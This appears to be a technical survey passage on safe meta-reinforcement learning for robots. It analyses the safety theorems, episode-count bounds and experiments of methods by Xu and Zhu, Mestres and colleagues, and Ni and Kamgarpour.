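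Worst-task training also depends on sampling the tasks where the meta-policy is infeasible. Suppose these make up 5% of all tasks. A random batch of 20 tasks contains none of them about 36% of the time, and getting that chance below 5% takes a batch of at least 59. An outer loop that draws new tasks in every iteration will eventually sample some of them, but the theorem requires feasibility in every task in the distribution, not just those sampled so far.

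### Safety and near-optimality

The safety argument alone would allow a method that never changes its policy, so Xu and Zhu also prove a lower bound on the adapted policies' return. As in their 2024 paper, they compare the adapted policy with the best policy for each task. Many analyses of MAML use a weaker standard, adaptation from the best possible meta-policy, which may itself be poor if the tasks differ.

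Let $\pi_{i,\varepsilon}^*$ be the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost in task $i$ is at most $d-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0$ it is the best feasible policy, and for $\varepsilon>0$ a more conservative one. Two quantities describe how different the tasks are. $V_\varepsilon$ is the average KL divergence between these policies and a shared starting policy, and $R$ is an upper limit on that divergence in any task. The theorem assumes exact values, the full penalties $k_R$ and $k_C$ and a meta-policy that solves the outer problem. With a relaxation of $\delta=2k_CR-\varepsilon$, the policy after one adaptation step satisfies

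$$\mathbb{E}_i[J_i(\pi_i')]\ge\mathbb{E}_i[J_i(\pi_{i,\varepsilon}^*)]-2k_RV_\varepsilon,\qquad J_{C,i}(\pi_i')-d\le2k_CR-\varepsilon\;\text{ for every task }i.$$

The factors of 2 come from using the error bound twice. For a shared policy that meets the outer constraint, the surrogate may overestimate the cost of $\pi_{i,\varepsilon}^*$ by up to $k_CR$, and the adaptation step adds a penalty of up to $k_CR$. The total is at most $d-\varepsilon+2k_CR$, which is the relaxed limit, so $\pi_{i,\varepsilon}^*$ is feasible for the adaptation step. The policy that the step selects therefore has a penalized return at least as high as that of $\pi_{i,\varepsilon}^*$, which can understate the true return of $\pi_{i,\varepsilon}^*$ by at most $2k_R$ times the divergence. Averaging over tasks gives $V_\varepsilon$. The trained meta-policy does at least as well as this shared policy because it maximizes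 the average return after adaptation.

The number $\varepsilon$ sets a trade-off, and Xu and Zhu single out its two ends.

| Choice of $\varepsilon$ | Cost of the adapted policy | Standard for its return |
|---|---|---|
| $2k_CR$ | at most $d$ in every task | best policy with cost at most $d-2k_CR$ |
| 0 | up to $2k_CR$ over the limit | best feasible policy |

The theorem does not give both near-optimality and anytime safety at full strength, although the paper's title names both. A strictly safe method is close to the best policy that leaves a safety margin of $2k_CR$. If reward depends heavily on using the whole cost budget, that policy may earn much less than the best policy without the margin.

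The result is useful for short horizons and very similar tasks. Suppose every advantage is at most 1, $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, and the cost limit is 5 out of a possible 10. If $R=0.005$, about the divergence between a 50–50 choice and a 55–45 choice, the required margin is 1.8. The adapted policy is then feasible, and its average return is within 1.8 of that of the best policy with a cost of at most 3.2. If $R=0.02$, about the divergence between a 50–50 choice and a 60–40 choice, the margin is 7.2. The comparison policy would then need a cost of at most −2.2, which is impossible, so the theorem guarantees nothing about return.

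With $\gamma=0.99$ and a limit of 10, the margin exceeds the limit once $R$ is above 0.00025, which corresponds to the difference between 50% and about 51%. In a long task, then, the guarantee of a good return is lost. The strict safety guarantee still holds, because it follows from the feasible start and the form of each update, however different the tasks are, as long as a common feasible policy exists.

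This result covers much more than Khattar and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the excess cost of a randomly drawn CRPO policy on average over tasks. Here, each policy is feasible in each task, including the policy that runs first.

### What the updates need to know about the task

Ni and Kamgarpour accept that Xu and Zhu prove safe exploration, but say the proof assumes "that the test task is known". This is essentially right for the updates, because the step in task $i$ depends on the current policy's true expected cost $J_{C,i}(\pi)$, its reward and cost advantages, and the distribution of states it visits, all in the new task. The proof takes these quantities as given. It does not need a full model of the task, since an oracle that evaluated each policy exactly before the next update would be enough, but an agent in an unfamiliar task has neither.

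If the meta-policy is feasible in every task of the distribution, it is also feasible in a new task from that distribution, even when no one knows which task it is. Once the policy is updated, its feasibility is no longer certain.

The algorithm can run without a known task by estimating costs and advantages from the current policy's episodes, but it then loses the guarantee. In the two-action example, the starting policy has a true cost of 0.3. Suppose each episode is a single choice and the agent runs 20 of them. If it chooses action A in only four, the estimated cost is 0.2, and the update uses a margin of 0.3 instead of the true 0.2. It then raises the probability of A to 0.507, slightly over the limit. The chance of drawing four or fewer such episodes is about 24%. The update's penalties account for the shift in visited states but not for sampling error, although they may absorb some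 of it in practice because the worst case they guard against is rare.

Li and colleagues also credit Xu and Zhu with an anytime safety guarantee, but they raise a related objection to every method that adapts policy parameters. They say these methods require computationally intensive optimization in the inner loop, need fresh episodes from the current policy, and lack an explicit measure of how uncertain the agent is about its task. The closed form addresses the computation but not the uncertainty, since the same estimated margin leads to the same update whether it comes from 5 episodes or 500.

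Some evidence suggests that the method can remain safe without the assumption. Ni and Kamgarpour used it as a baseline in a small gridworld where the test task was unknown, and report that it explored safely in their ten test tasks. All the methods they compared started from the same policy, which was feasible in every task.

### Locomotion and navigation experiments

Xu and Zhu tested their method in six simulated environments. Three are locomotion tasks with the Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper robots. The other three, Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle, involve avoiding collisions. They compared the method with Meta-CPO, MAML with a penalty on cost, and Meta-CRPO, which runs CRPO from a learned starting policy. Each baseline handles cost differently, so the comparison is broader than Cho and Sun's.

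Xu and Zhu also used a stricter measure of cost. Cho and Sun plotted average costs, whereas Xu and Zhu plotted the highest cost in any validation or test task, next to the average reward. A single infeasible task pushes this curve over the limit, so it is the right measure for a method meant to ensure feasibility in every task. During meta-training, they evaluated the policy one adaptation step after the meta-policy. In the test, they followed adaptation for about 15 steps, so the curves also show the intermediate policies.

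| | Half-Cheetah | Point-Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Training iterations | 300 | 500 |
| Range of the test plot for average reward | −120 to −40 | 15 to 45 |
| Range of the test plot for highest cost | 9.5 to 12.5 | 5 to 25 |

The methods differ much less in cost in Half-Cheetah, where the plot's cost axis spans about three units for all the methods together, than in Point-Circle, where it spans about twenty. A method that exceeds the cost limit in Half-Cheetah therefore does so by a small amount, and a fairly small safety margin would have kept it under the limit.

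Xu and Zhu report better returns than existing methods, strict compliance with the constraints, and up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing. If these percentages are reductions in time per iteration, the slowest baseline took about 3.3 times as long in training and twice as long in testing. Their charts for Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle, which show normalized times up to about 3, fit that reading. The method saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of episodes a robot has to run, which is usually what limits learning outside a simulator.

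Part of the speedup over Meta-CPO may come from Cho and Sun's use of a general solver where a formula would have worked. Meta-CPO would have been a faster baseline with that formula, but it would still need second derivatives in the outer loop, so the Hessian-free meta-gradient would probably remain somewhat faster.

The safety results are harder to attribute to one cause. Xu and Zhu's method differs from the baselines in its update and in the constraint on its meta-policy, and a feasible start helps any inner loop. Running CPO and CRPO from Xu and Zhu's meta-policy would show how much the update contributes. Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld comparison suggests that the starting policy matters, since all of their methods explored safely from a shared feasible start.

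### Masking unsafe actions

A few months earlier, Yuan, Xu and Zhu had tried a more direct way to ensure safety at all times. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* uses a mask between the learned policy and the robot to reduce the probability of unsafe actions to a very small value. The mask provides this guarantee at every step of every episode, even if the learned policy is unsafe, so the guarantee does not depend on a good meta-policy or a cautious update.

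The masked policy's probability of taking an unsafe action at each step has to be very small. If it is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one unsafe action in a 200-step episode is about 18%. To bring that chance below 1%, the probability per step must fall to about one in 20,000.

Because the mask handles safety, the outer loop can be designed to learn quickly from a sequence of tasks. It treats the choice of starting parameters as a reinforcement learning problem in which the current task is the state and the parameters for the next task are the action. This formulation assumes that each task depends on the previous one. An off-policy algorithm solves the problem and can reuse data from earlier choices, so the outer loop needs fewer tasks than a method that learns only from the latest ones.

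Masking unsafe actions requires knowing which actions are unsafe before the robot tries them. In Frozen Lake, that means knowing where the holes are and where the agent may slide. For a fast-moving robot, it means knowing the dynamics well enough to look ahead, because a car can reach the point where braking no longer prevents a crash several steps before the crash happens. If a new task changes only the reward, such as the target speed or the goal position, the designer can supply this knowledge once. If the task moves the hazards or changes the ground friction, the mask depends on information that the agent is supposed to learn by adapting, unless sensors provide it in time.

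## How many episodes a safe update needs

Xu and Zhu's theorem assumes the exact costs and advantages are known, but an agent in an unfamiliar task has to estimate them, typically from about 20 episodes per update. That is usually too few to establish that the current policy keeps expected cost under the limit, let alone that the updated one will.

### Certifying one policy

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to fall below the true mean. Suppose every episode costs between 0 and $B$, and $n$ independent episodes of a fixed policy have an average cost of $\bar C$. In the form that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, use, the inequality states that

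$$J_C(\pi)\le\bar C+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/q)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-q$. For 20 episodes, costs of up to 100 and $q=0.05$, the error margin on the right is about 27. An agent with a cost limit of 10 therefore cannot certify any policy from 20 episodes this way, even if all 20 cost nothing. An error margin of 10 takes 150 episodes. An error margin of 1, which a policy with an average cost of 9 would need, takes about 15,000.

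Even with a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, 20 episodes would be too few to certify a limit of 10. A policy that costs 100 in 13% of its episodes and nothing in the rest has an expected cost of 13, yet it has a 6% chance of going 20 episodes without any cost. No method could therefore rule it out at 95% confidence from 20 cost-free episodes alone. Certifying the limit at that confidence would take 29 cost-free episodes.

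If costs vary little, the agent can do better. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's interval always assumes the largest variance that the range allows. When the variance $V$ is known, Bennett's inequality gives a different error margin:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/q)}{n}}+\frac{B\ln(1/q)}{3n}.$$

Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance instead, which makes its second term larger. The table shows all three bounds for costs between 0 and 100 with a standard deviation of 8, as in the earlier example of 20 episodes.

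| Bound | Error margin at 20 episodes | Episodes for an error margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 27 | 15,000 |
| Bennett, variance known | 9.4 | 570 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 50 | 1,780 |

With 20 episodes, the empirical Bernstein bound is the loosest of the three, because its second term alone is 45. It becomes tighter than Hoeffding's at about 75 episodes. A small sample may have missed the rare high-cost episodes, so its low variance is weak evidence that the true variance is low.

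A larger safety margin also reduces the number of episodes needed. If a policy's average cost is 4, the estimate can be off by up to 6 instead of 1, which takes 416 episodes by Hoeffding's inequality. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same inequality to decide how long to run a known safe policy before exploring. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of that policy's safety margin.

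Earlier tasks can supply some of the missing knowledge. If training shows that no episode costs more than 20, then $B$ falls from 100 to 20 and an error margin of 1 requires about 600 episodes. But this assumes that the new task resembles the old ones, which the inequality does not test.

Checking several policies raises the number of episodes again, because each check is another chance to be wrong. With five policies and a 5% chance of error for each, the chance of at least one error can reach 25%. Keeping the total at 5% means allowing 1% for each policy, so an error margin of 1 takes about 23,000 episodes per policy, or 115,000 for all five. Repeated checks on one policy cause the same problem if the agent stops as soon as the result looks good. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) constructs confidence sequences, which adapt to the variance and stay valid however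 often the agent checks.

### Predicting the next policy

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that data used to choose a candidate give a biased estimate of its quality, and recommends keeping fresh data for the final test. In reinforcement learning, fresh data about a new policy come from running it. The agent must not run the policy before establishing that it is safe, so it has only the old policy's episodes to test it with.

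Let $x$ be the change in the parameters, $\hat c$ the estimated excess of the current policy over the limit and $\hat b$ the estimated cost gradient. The new policy's true excess is at most

$$\hat c+\hat b^\top x+e_0+e_1\|x\|+\tfrac L2\|x\|^2.$$

The error in the estimated cost, $e_0$, is present even if the policy does not change. The error in the gradient, $e_1$, has an effect proportional to the size of the step. The last term is the error from linearization, where $L$ limits how fast the true gradient can change. CPO's worst-case bound and Xu and Zhu's penalties leave out both sampling errors, $e_0$ and $e_1$.

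If $e_0=1$, $e_1=5$, $L=40$ and the step has length 0.2, the three errors are 1, 1 and 0.8, or 2.8 in total. Four times as many episodes would halve the first two and bring the total to 1.8. Halving the step instead would bring it to 1.7 without extra episodes, but the policy would learn more slowly.

The gradient is harder to estimate than the cost. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) derived error margins for both in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*. If the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities are at most 1 in size, the gradient's margin is roughly $2/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ times the cost's. At $\gamma=0.99$, this ratio is 20, so the two errors matter equally at a step length of 0.05, and the gradient error matters more for longer steps.

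### RL-SGF

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, account for all three errors in an algorithm for a single task, Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow (RL-SGF). With $\hat g$ for the estimated reward gradient, each update solves

$$\max_x\;\hat g^\top x-\frac{1}{2h}\|x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\alpha h\,\hat c+\hat b^\top x+\frac{1}{2h}\|x\|^2\le0.$$

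The step size is $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant with $\alpha h<1$. This is a convex quadratically constrained quadratic program, with a squared term in both the objective and the constraint.

The squared term in the constraint allows for linearization error, and if $h$ is below $1/L$, it is larger than the worst possible error. (The paper states this condition with a constant for how fast the cost itself changes, but the argument holds only with the constant for how fast the cost's gradient changes.) With exact estimates, updating a policy with excess $c\le0$ then gives one with excess at most $(1-\alpha h)c$. At $\alpha h=0.5$, an update can use up at most half of the safety margin.

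The solution has a closed form:

$$x=\frac{h}{1+u}(\hat g-u\hat b),\qquad u=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\|\hat g+\hat b\|}{\sqrt{\|\hat b\|^2-2\alpha\hat c}}-1\Big).$$

The number $u$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, but the algorithm computes it from scratch at every update, so it doesn't have to grow from zero. The steps for the earlier two-parameter example, with $g=(1,1)$, $b=(1,0)$, $h=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, are as follows.

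| Excess $c$ | Multiplier $u$ | Step | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | +0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.58 | (0.13, 0.32) | +0.13 |
| 0 | 1.24 | (−0.05, 0.22) | −0.05 |
| +0.1 | 1.50 | (−0.10, 0.20) | −0.10 |

When the cost is at the limit, CPO would leave the predicted cost unchanged, whereas RL-SGF lowers it slightly to allow for the linearization error. If the cost exceeds the limit by more than 0.5, the problem in this example has no solution.

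The estimates can be wrong by a certain amount before the new policy becomes infeasible. When the current policy appears feasible, this tolerance is

$$M=\frac{(1-\alpha h)|\hat c|+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac1h-L\big)\|x\|^2}{1+\|x\|}.$$

The numerator is the slack that the update leaves. The denominator reflects the two sampling errors, of which one counts in full and the other in proportion to the step. Mestres and colleagues require the number of episodes $N$ to satisfy

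$$N>\max\Big\{\frac{2\sigma_0^2\ln(1/q)}{M^2},\;\frac{2m\,\sigma_1^2\ln(m/q)}{M^2}\Big\},$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma_0$ bounds the size of an episode's total cost and $\sigma_1$ bounds each component of a single episode's gradient estimate. The next policy is then feasible with probability at least $1-2q$. A second version of the bound applies when the current policy appears slightly infeasible, so the algorithm can also recover from small violations.

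Because $M$ depends on the estimates, the agent computes them first, then checks the inequality and runs more episodes if the inequality doesn't hold. The stated probability applies to a single check with a batch size fixed in advance. An agent that keeps adding episodes until the check succeeds needs a smaller $q$ for each check, or a confidence sequence.

The convergence result is weaker than the safety result. With enough updates and enough episodes per update, at least one of the policies is close to a point that satisfies the KKT conditions. That point may be only a local optimum because the problem is not convex. The theorem also assumes that every policy in the sequence has an estimated cost within the limit, and it does not identify which policy is close to the KKT point, so finding that policy takes further estimates.

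### The navigation experiment

Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on a simulated agent that had to reach a target in a square area with five obstacles. One version could move in any direction, and the other steered like a two-wheeled robot. The first started from a hand-built policy that pointed away from the obstacles. The second started from random parameters, which were usually unsafe, to test whether it could recover. The baselines were CPO with Euclidean distance, as in Meta-CPO, and a Lagrangian method with a multiplier that started at 0 or 4. The table gives the average return over the last 100 updates and, in brackets, the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit.

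| Method | Free-moving agent | Two-wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, from 0 | −52.99 (26.68%) | −60.54 (2.17%) |
| Lagrangian, from 4 | −55.53 (85.37%) | −60.66 (83.28%) |
| CPO | −41.33 (99.88%) | −61.52 (99.72%) |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 (99.96%) | −48.01 (99.83%) |

RL-SGF was clearly safer than the Lagrangian method but hardly safer than CPO. For the free-moving agent, the figures work out to about 3 apparently infeasible policies for RL-SGF and 9 for CPO over five runs of 1,500 updates. The increase in the two-wheeled robot's return is more convincing.

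The limit was loose. Each timestep inside an obstacle added 0.99 to the cost, and each timestep outside subtracted at most 0.01. Over 50 timesteps, a policy that met the limit could still collide in about half of its episodes. For the two-wheeled robot, each timestep outside could subtract up to 0.05, so meeting the limit did not bound the chance of a collision.

The experiment also used far fewer episodes than the theorem requires. The free-moving agent ran 100 per update. Its safety margin could never exceed 0.32, the total credit for an episode without collisions. With $\alpha h=0.5$, a short step and $q=0.05$, the cost term in the bound alone requires about 235,000 episodes, or 60,000 with a sharper use of Hoeffding's inequality. With 800 parameters, the gradient term requires nearly 300 billion, even if no log-probability has a derivative above 1.

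Mestres and colleagues suggest that their bounds may be conservative for this environment. Even with 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of the policies appeared infeasible, and with 400 none did. This is good evidence that the algorithm works well in practice, although the true share of infeasible policies may differ, because the same noisy estimates are used both to choose the updates and to judge them.

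### The log-barrier method

Ni and Kamgarpour's 2023 method also keeps every policy feasible with high probability, and it comes with a stronger result about return. It uses LB-SGD, an algorithm from Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a single cost, the algorithm maximizes

$$J(\theta)+\eta\log\big(d-J_C(\theta)\big).$$

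The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the policy's expected cost approaches the limit. The objective's gradient is the reward gradient minus $\eta/(d-J_C)$ times the cost gradient, so the weight on the cost gradient rises as the safety margin shrinks. With $\eta=0.1$, the weight is 0.02 at a margin of 5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. In the earlier example, which had a limit of 0.5 and a choice between a rewarding action with a cost and an action without cost, the policy that maximizes this objective takes the costly action with probability $0.5-\eta$. A smaller $\eta$ gives up less reward but brings the policy closer to the limit.

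A fixed step could cross the barrier, so LB-SGD computes a lower confidence bound on the safety margin and shortens the step so that, with high probability, at least half of the margin remains.

Estimating the gradient of the barrier takes more episodes near the limit, because the formula divides by the safety margin, which is small and uncertain there. For a given accuracy, the number of episodes grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin. To come within about $\varepsilon$ of the best return, Ni and Kamgarpour set $\eta=\varepsilon$, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes per update and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, for a total of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$, ignoring logarithms. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 episodes for each of 100 updates, or a million in all, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the total by 64. These counts leave out the bound's constant factors.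 With one constraint, those include $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{22}$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

The final policy is near the global optimum, apart from an error that depends on how well the policy class can represent good behavior. The theorem assumes that the starting policy is known to keep expected cost below the limit by a positive margin, that some direction leads away from the limit whenever the policy is near it, and that policies stay random enough to keep exploring.

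Model-based methods, which learn the transition probabilities, can need far fewer episodes in small problems. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves a bound of order $|S||A|H^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ on the number of episodes needed to return a policy with no violation, where $H$ is the episode length and $\zeta$ measures the size of the feasible region. The safety guarantee covers only the returned policy, whereas LB-SGD's covers every policy it runs.

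Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a grid of 36 cells with two constraints. They used 3,000 episodes per update because smaller batches gave noisy gradients and step sizes near the limit. After 4,000 updates, or 12 million episodes, the policy's safety margin was about 0.02. A simpler log-barrier method with a fixed step learned faster and also stayed safe, but only after manual tuning. The researchers acknowledge that any of these algorithms may occasionally produce an infeasible policy, and suggest returning to an earlier policy, running more episodes and taking a smaller step when that happens.

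### The cost as an inner loop

No published study appears to have used RL-SGF or LB-SGD as the inner loop of a meta-learner, so the figures below are inferences from the single-task results.

| Inner loop | Episodes per update | Five updates |
|---|---|---|
| Typical MAML setting | 20 | 100 |
| RL-SGF, as in the navigation experiment | 100 | 500 |
| LB-SGD, as in the gridworld | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| RL-SGF with certified costs | 5,800, rising to 1.5 million | 2 million |

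The last row is for episode costs between 0 and 100, a cost limit of 10, a meta-policy with an expected cost of 6, and a 5% chance of error over all five updates. It assumes short steps that each use half the remaining safety margin, so each update needs four times as many episodes as the one before. It also treats the gradient as exact, which makes the estimate optimistic.

A robot could perhaps run 500 episodes, but the theorem no longer applies at that number. Five updates also may not achieve much, since both algorithms ran for more than a thousand updates in experiments. A good meta-policy would start the robot closer to a good policy for the new task, as it does for CRPO.

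The meta-policy's safety margin matters at least as much. Doubling it cuts the number of episodes needed for a certified RL-SGF update to a quarter, and for a log-barrier gradient of given accuracy to a sixteenth. In the two-parameter example, Meta-CPO's outer loop pushes the meta-policy up to the limit, which would leave no margin. To keep certified updates practical, the outer loop would have to penalize the number of episodes they need. Ni and Kamgarpour's 2026 method instead learns candidate policies during training, so the number of test episodes depends on how varied the tasks are.

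## Adapting safely when the new task is unknown, 2026

A certified gradient step takes many episodes, partly because the agent has to estimate hundreds or thousands of gradient components in an unfamiliar task. Ni and Kamgarpour's method, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, takes no gradient steps in the new task. Training produces a set of candidate policies, each near-optimal for some task, and one safe policy that is feasible in every task. In the new task, the agent picks a candidate and mixes it with the safe policy. It gives the candidate more weight as long as the observed returns and costs match the predictions from training.

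Selection and mixing make the cost of the next policy much easier to predict. If the agent runs the candidate $\pi_l$ in a share $w$ of its episodes and the safe policy $\pi_s$ in the rest, the expected cost is exactly

$$(1-w)\,J_C(\pi_s)+w\,J_C(\pi_l).$$

This formula uses no surrogate and has no linearization error, and the agent only has to estimate averages. However, the agent is limited to behavior that training already produced.

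### Covering the tasks with a finite set

Ni and Kamgarpour define the distance between two tasks as the largest of their differences in reward, cost, starting states and transition probabilities. They scale rewards and costs to at most 1 per step. The expected return or cost of any policy then differs by at most $\varepsilon L$ between two tasks at distance $\varepsilon$, where

$$L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

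When $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 190, so a distance of 0.001 can change an expected cost by up to 0.19. Training runs in a simulator and goes as follows.

1. Draw a large number of tasks and compare them in pairs.
2. Select tasks one at a time, always the one with the most uncovered tasks within distance $\varepsilon$, until nearly all the drawn tasks are covered.
3. If the sample is too small to show that the selected tasks also cover the distribution, double it and start again.
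4. For each selected task, compute a near-optimal policy and record its expected return and cost.
5. Compute one policy with a safety margin of at least $\xi$ in every selected task, and record its expected return and cost in each.

The safe policy exists only if some policy keeps expected cost below the limit by a margin in every task, an assumption Xu and Zhu also make.

Each candidate is stored with the predicted return and cost of both itself and the safe policy. Together, these predictions form a hypothesis about the new task, which the agent can test by running episodes.

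### Testing one candidate at a time

The test phase works as follows.

1. Pick the remaining candidate with the highest predicted return, and set its weight to zero.
2. Run episodes with the current mixture and average their returns and costs.
3. If either average differs from its prediction by more than sampling noise and training error can explain, discard the candidate and go back to the first item.
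4. Once enough episodes agree with the predictions, raise the candidate's weight and start new averages.
5. After a set number of increases, keep the weight fixed and continue running the mixture.

When the weight is zero, the agent runs only the safe policy, but it can already discard candidates. If the safe policy slips into a hazard more often than a candidate's hypothesis predicts, the hypothesis is wrong, and the agent can drop the candidate without running it.

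Picking the candidate with the highest predicted return is an instance of optimism, a common principle in exploration. With high probability, the agent never discards the candidate from a training task close to the new one, so the candidate it picks always has a predicted return at least as high. If the chosen candidate achieves its predicted return, it is good enough, even if its hypothesis about the task is wrong in other ways.

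### How quickly the candidate gains weight

The safety proof requires $(8L+18)\varepsilon\le\xi$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of $\xi=1$, this means $\varepsilon\le1/1538$, so the selected tasks must lie very close together. At the largest allowed $\varepsilon$, the theory guarantees only a candidate whose return is within about 5.4 of the best, and no return can exceed 10. A tenfold smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this gap to about 0.54.

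The first weight has to be safe even if the candidate incurs the highest possible cost at every step. With $v$ for the safe policy's recorded margin, it is

$$w_1=\frac{v-2\varepsilon(L+2)}{v-2\varepsilon(L+2)+2/(1-\gamma)}.$$

For a margin of 1, this value is 0.036 at $\varepsilon=1/1538$ and at most about 0.048 no matter how small $\varepsilon$ is. The candidate therefore gets fewer than one in twenty episodes at first.

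Later increases can be larger, because the agent has seen what the mixture costs. They follow the rule

$$w_{m+1}=\frac{3v\,w_m}{(2+w_m)\,v+(4L+9)\,\varepsilon}.$$

The closed form in the paper's main text omits a factor of $\varepsilon$ that the appendix includes. While the weight is small, each increase multiplies it by up to 1.5. The weight can never exceed $1-(4L+9)\varepsilon/v$, which is exactly one half at $\varepsilon=1/1538$ and a margin of 1. So at the largest permitted $\varepsilon$, the agent must always run the safe policy in at least half of its episodes.

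Before each increase, the agent needs about

$$\frac{32\ln(4K/q)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,v_m^2}$$

episodes, where $K$ is the total number of test episodes, $q$ sets the confidence and $v_m$ is the predicted margin of the current mixture. The table gives the result for $\varepsilon=1/15{,}380$, a safe policy with a margin of 1, a candidate exactly at the cost limit, $K$ of 10 million and $q=0.0007$.

| Increases | Candidate's weight | Episodes so far |
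|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 79,000 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 460,000 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 1.1 million |
| 13 | 0.79 | 3.7 million |

The waiting times grow because a mixture closer to the limit has a smaller margin, which takes more episodes to confirm. These figures apply to a candidate that passes every check. A robot limited to 500 episodes would run only the safe policy.

### A feasible mixture can include an infeasible policy

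Suppose the cost limit is 10, the safe policy has an expected cost of 4 and the candidate has one of 24. With a weight of 0.2 on the candidate, the mixture's expected cost is

$$0.8\times4+0.2\times24=8,$$

so the mixture is feasible. But the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. One episode in five therefore has an expected cost of 24, more than twice the limit. Any feasible policy can exceed the limit in single episodes through bad luck, whereas here the policy that runs the episode is itself infeasible. The limit holds only on average over the draw.

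Redrawing the policy at every step would not solve the problem. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, switching between them could steer the robot straight into it. The safety proof also depends on the overall cost being a weighted average of the two policies' costs, which would no longer be true.

In the table's setting, suppose a candidate exceeds the limit by 10, about the most the scaling allows. With a weight of 0.046 on that candidate, the mixture still has a margin of about 0.49, so every episode counts as safe exploration under the theorem. If the candidate's return is as predicted, the agent takes about 24,000 episodes to detect the excess cost, and it runs the candidate in about 1,100 of them.

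Much of this delay comes from averaging both policies' episodes together, which dilutes the evidence against the candidate. The agent knows which policy ran each episode, so it could also keep a separate average for the candidate. It would then detect an excess of 10 after about 50 of the candidate's episodes.

Where the cost measures collisions with people, it seems hard to defend a known share of episodes under a policy that may be dangerous.

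### The theorem and the covering number

The number of test episodes depends on the covering number $\mathcal N_\varepsilon$, the smallest number of tasks such that a new task lies within $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them with probability at least $1-q$. Suppose tasks differ in only one parameter, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the distance between two tasks is the difference in that parameter. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, 50 tasks cover the whole range. With two such parameters, covering the square takes 2,500 tasks. If most tasks fall in a small part of the range, far fewer are enough.

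The theorem states that, with probability at least

$$1-26q-9q\ln\mathcal N_\varepsilon,$$

every mixture that the agent runs in the new task is feasible, and the total shortfall in expected return over $K$ episodes is at most of the order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal N_\varepsilon K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\xi}+\frac{\varepsilon K}{\xi(1-\gamma)^3},$$

ignoring logarithms. Averaged over episodes, the first term shrinks as $K$ grows. The second does not, because the candidates are only near-optimal.

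This probability covers both the draw of the task and the randomness in the sampled episodes. With a covering number of 100, an overall probability of 95% requires $q$ of about 0.0007. Training then has to start with more than 100 million simulated tasks and compare them in pairs. If the new task is a rare one that the selected tasks do not cover, the theorem guarantees nothing, even for the safe policy.

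To return a feasible policy within about $\varepsilon$ of the best return, the agent needs on the order of

$$\frac{\mathcal N_{\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}$$

timesteps. The subscript means that the selected tasks must lie much closer together than $\varepsilon$. The returned policy is a random draw from all the mixtures that the agent ran, including the cautious early ones.

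The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, whereas the best earlier model-based bound that Ni and Kamgarpour cite, for a method called DOPE+, grows with the square of that number. But the covering number depends on the accuracy. If $k$ parameters vary independently over fixed ranges, the covering number grows as $\varepsilon^{-k}$ and the whole bound as $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$. With four parameters, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of timesteps by 64, as it does for the log-barrier method. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when tasks are this varied.

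They also prove a matching lower bound. For some distributions of tasks, any algorithm needs at least as many samples as theirs, up to logarithmic factors, to return a near-optimal and feasible policy. This holds even for an algorithm that can query any state and action and need not explore safely, so in these hardest cases safe exploration worsens the rate by at most logarithmic factors.

The conference summary describes the guarantees as "essentially the best achievable", which is true for worst-case distributions. The proof uses a uniform distribution over tasks that differ only in single transition probabilities, hidden in different parts of a large state space, so the agent has to check these places one by one. A better algorithm could be much faster when a few episodes reveal which task the agent is in, and Ni and Kamgarpour suggest studying such structure in future work.

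### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent earns a reward of 10 per step once it reaches the goal and incurs a cost of 10 whenever it enters an unsafe cell in the third or fifth column. The limit on expected discounted cost is 1.5, with $\gamma=0.9$. Entering an unsafe cell at step 5 adds about 5.9 to the discounted cost, so the limit permits one such entry in roughly a quarter of episodes.

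The tasks differ only in their noise level, the probability that a random move replaces the intended one. Noise levels lie between 0 and 0.5 and come from a truncated normal distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.03. The best policy takes a short route up the fourth column, between the unsafe cells, when noise is low, and a longer route around the edge of the grid when noise is high.

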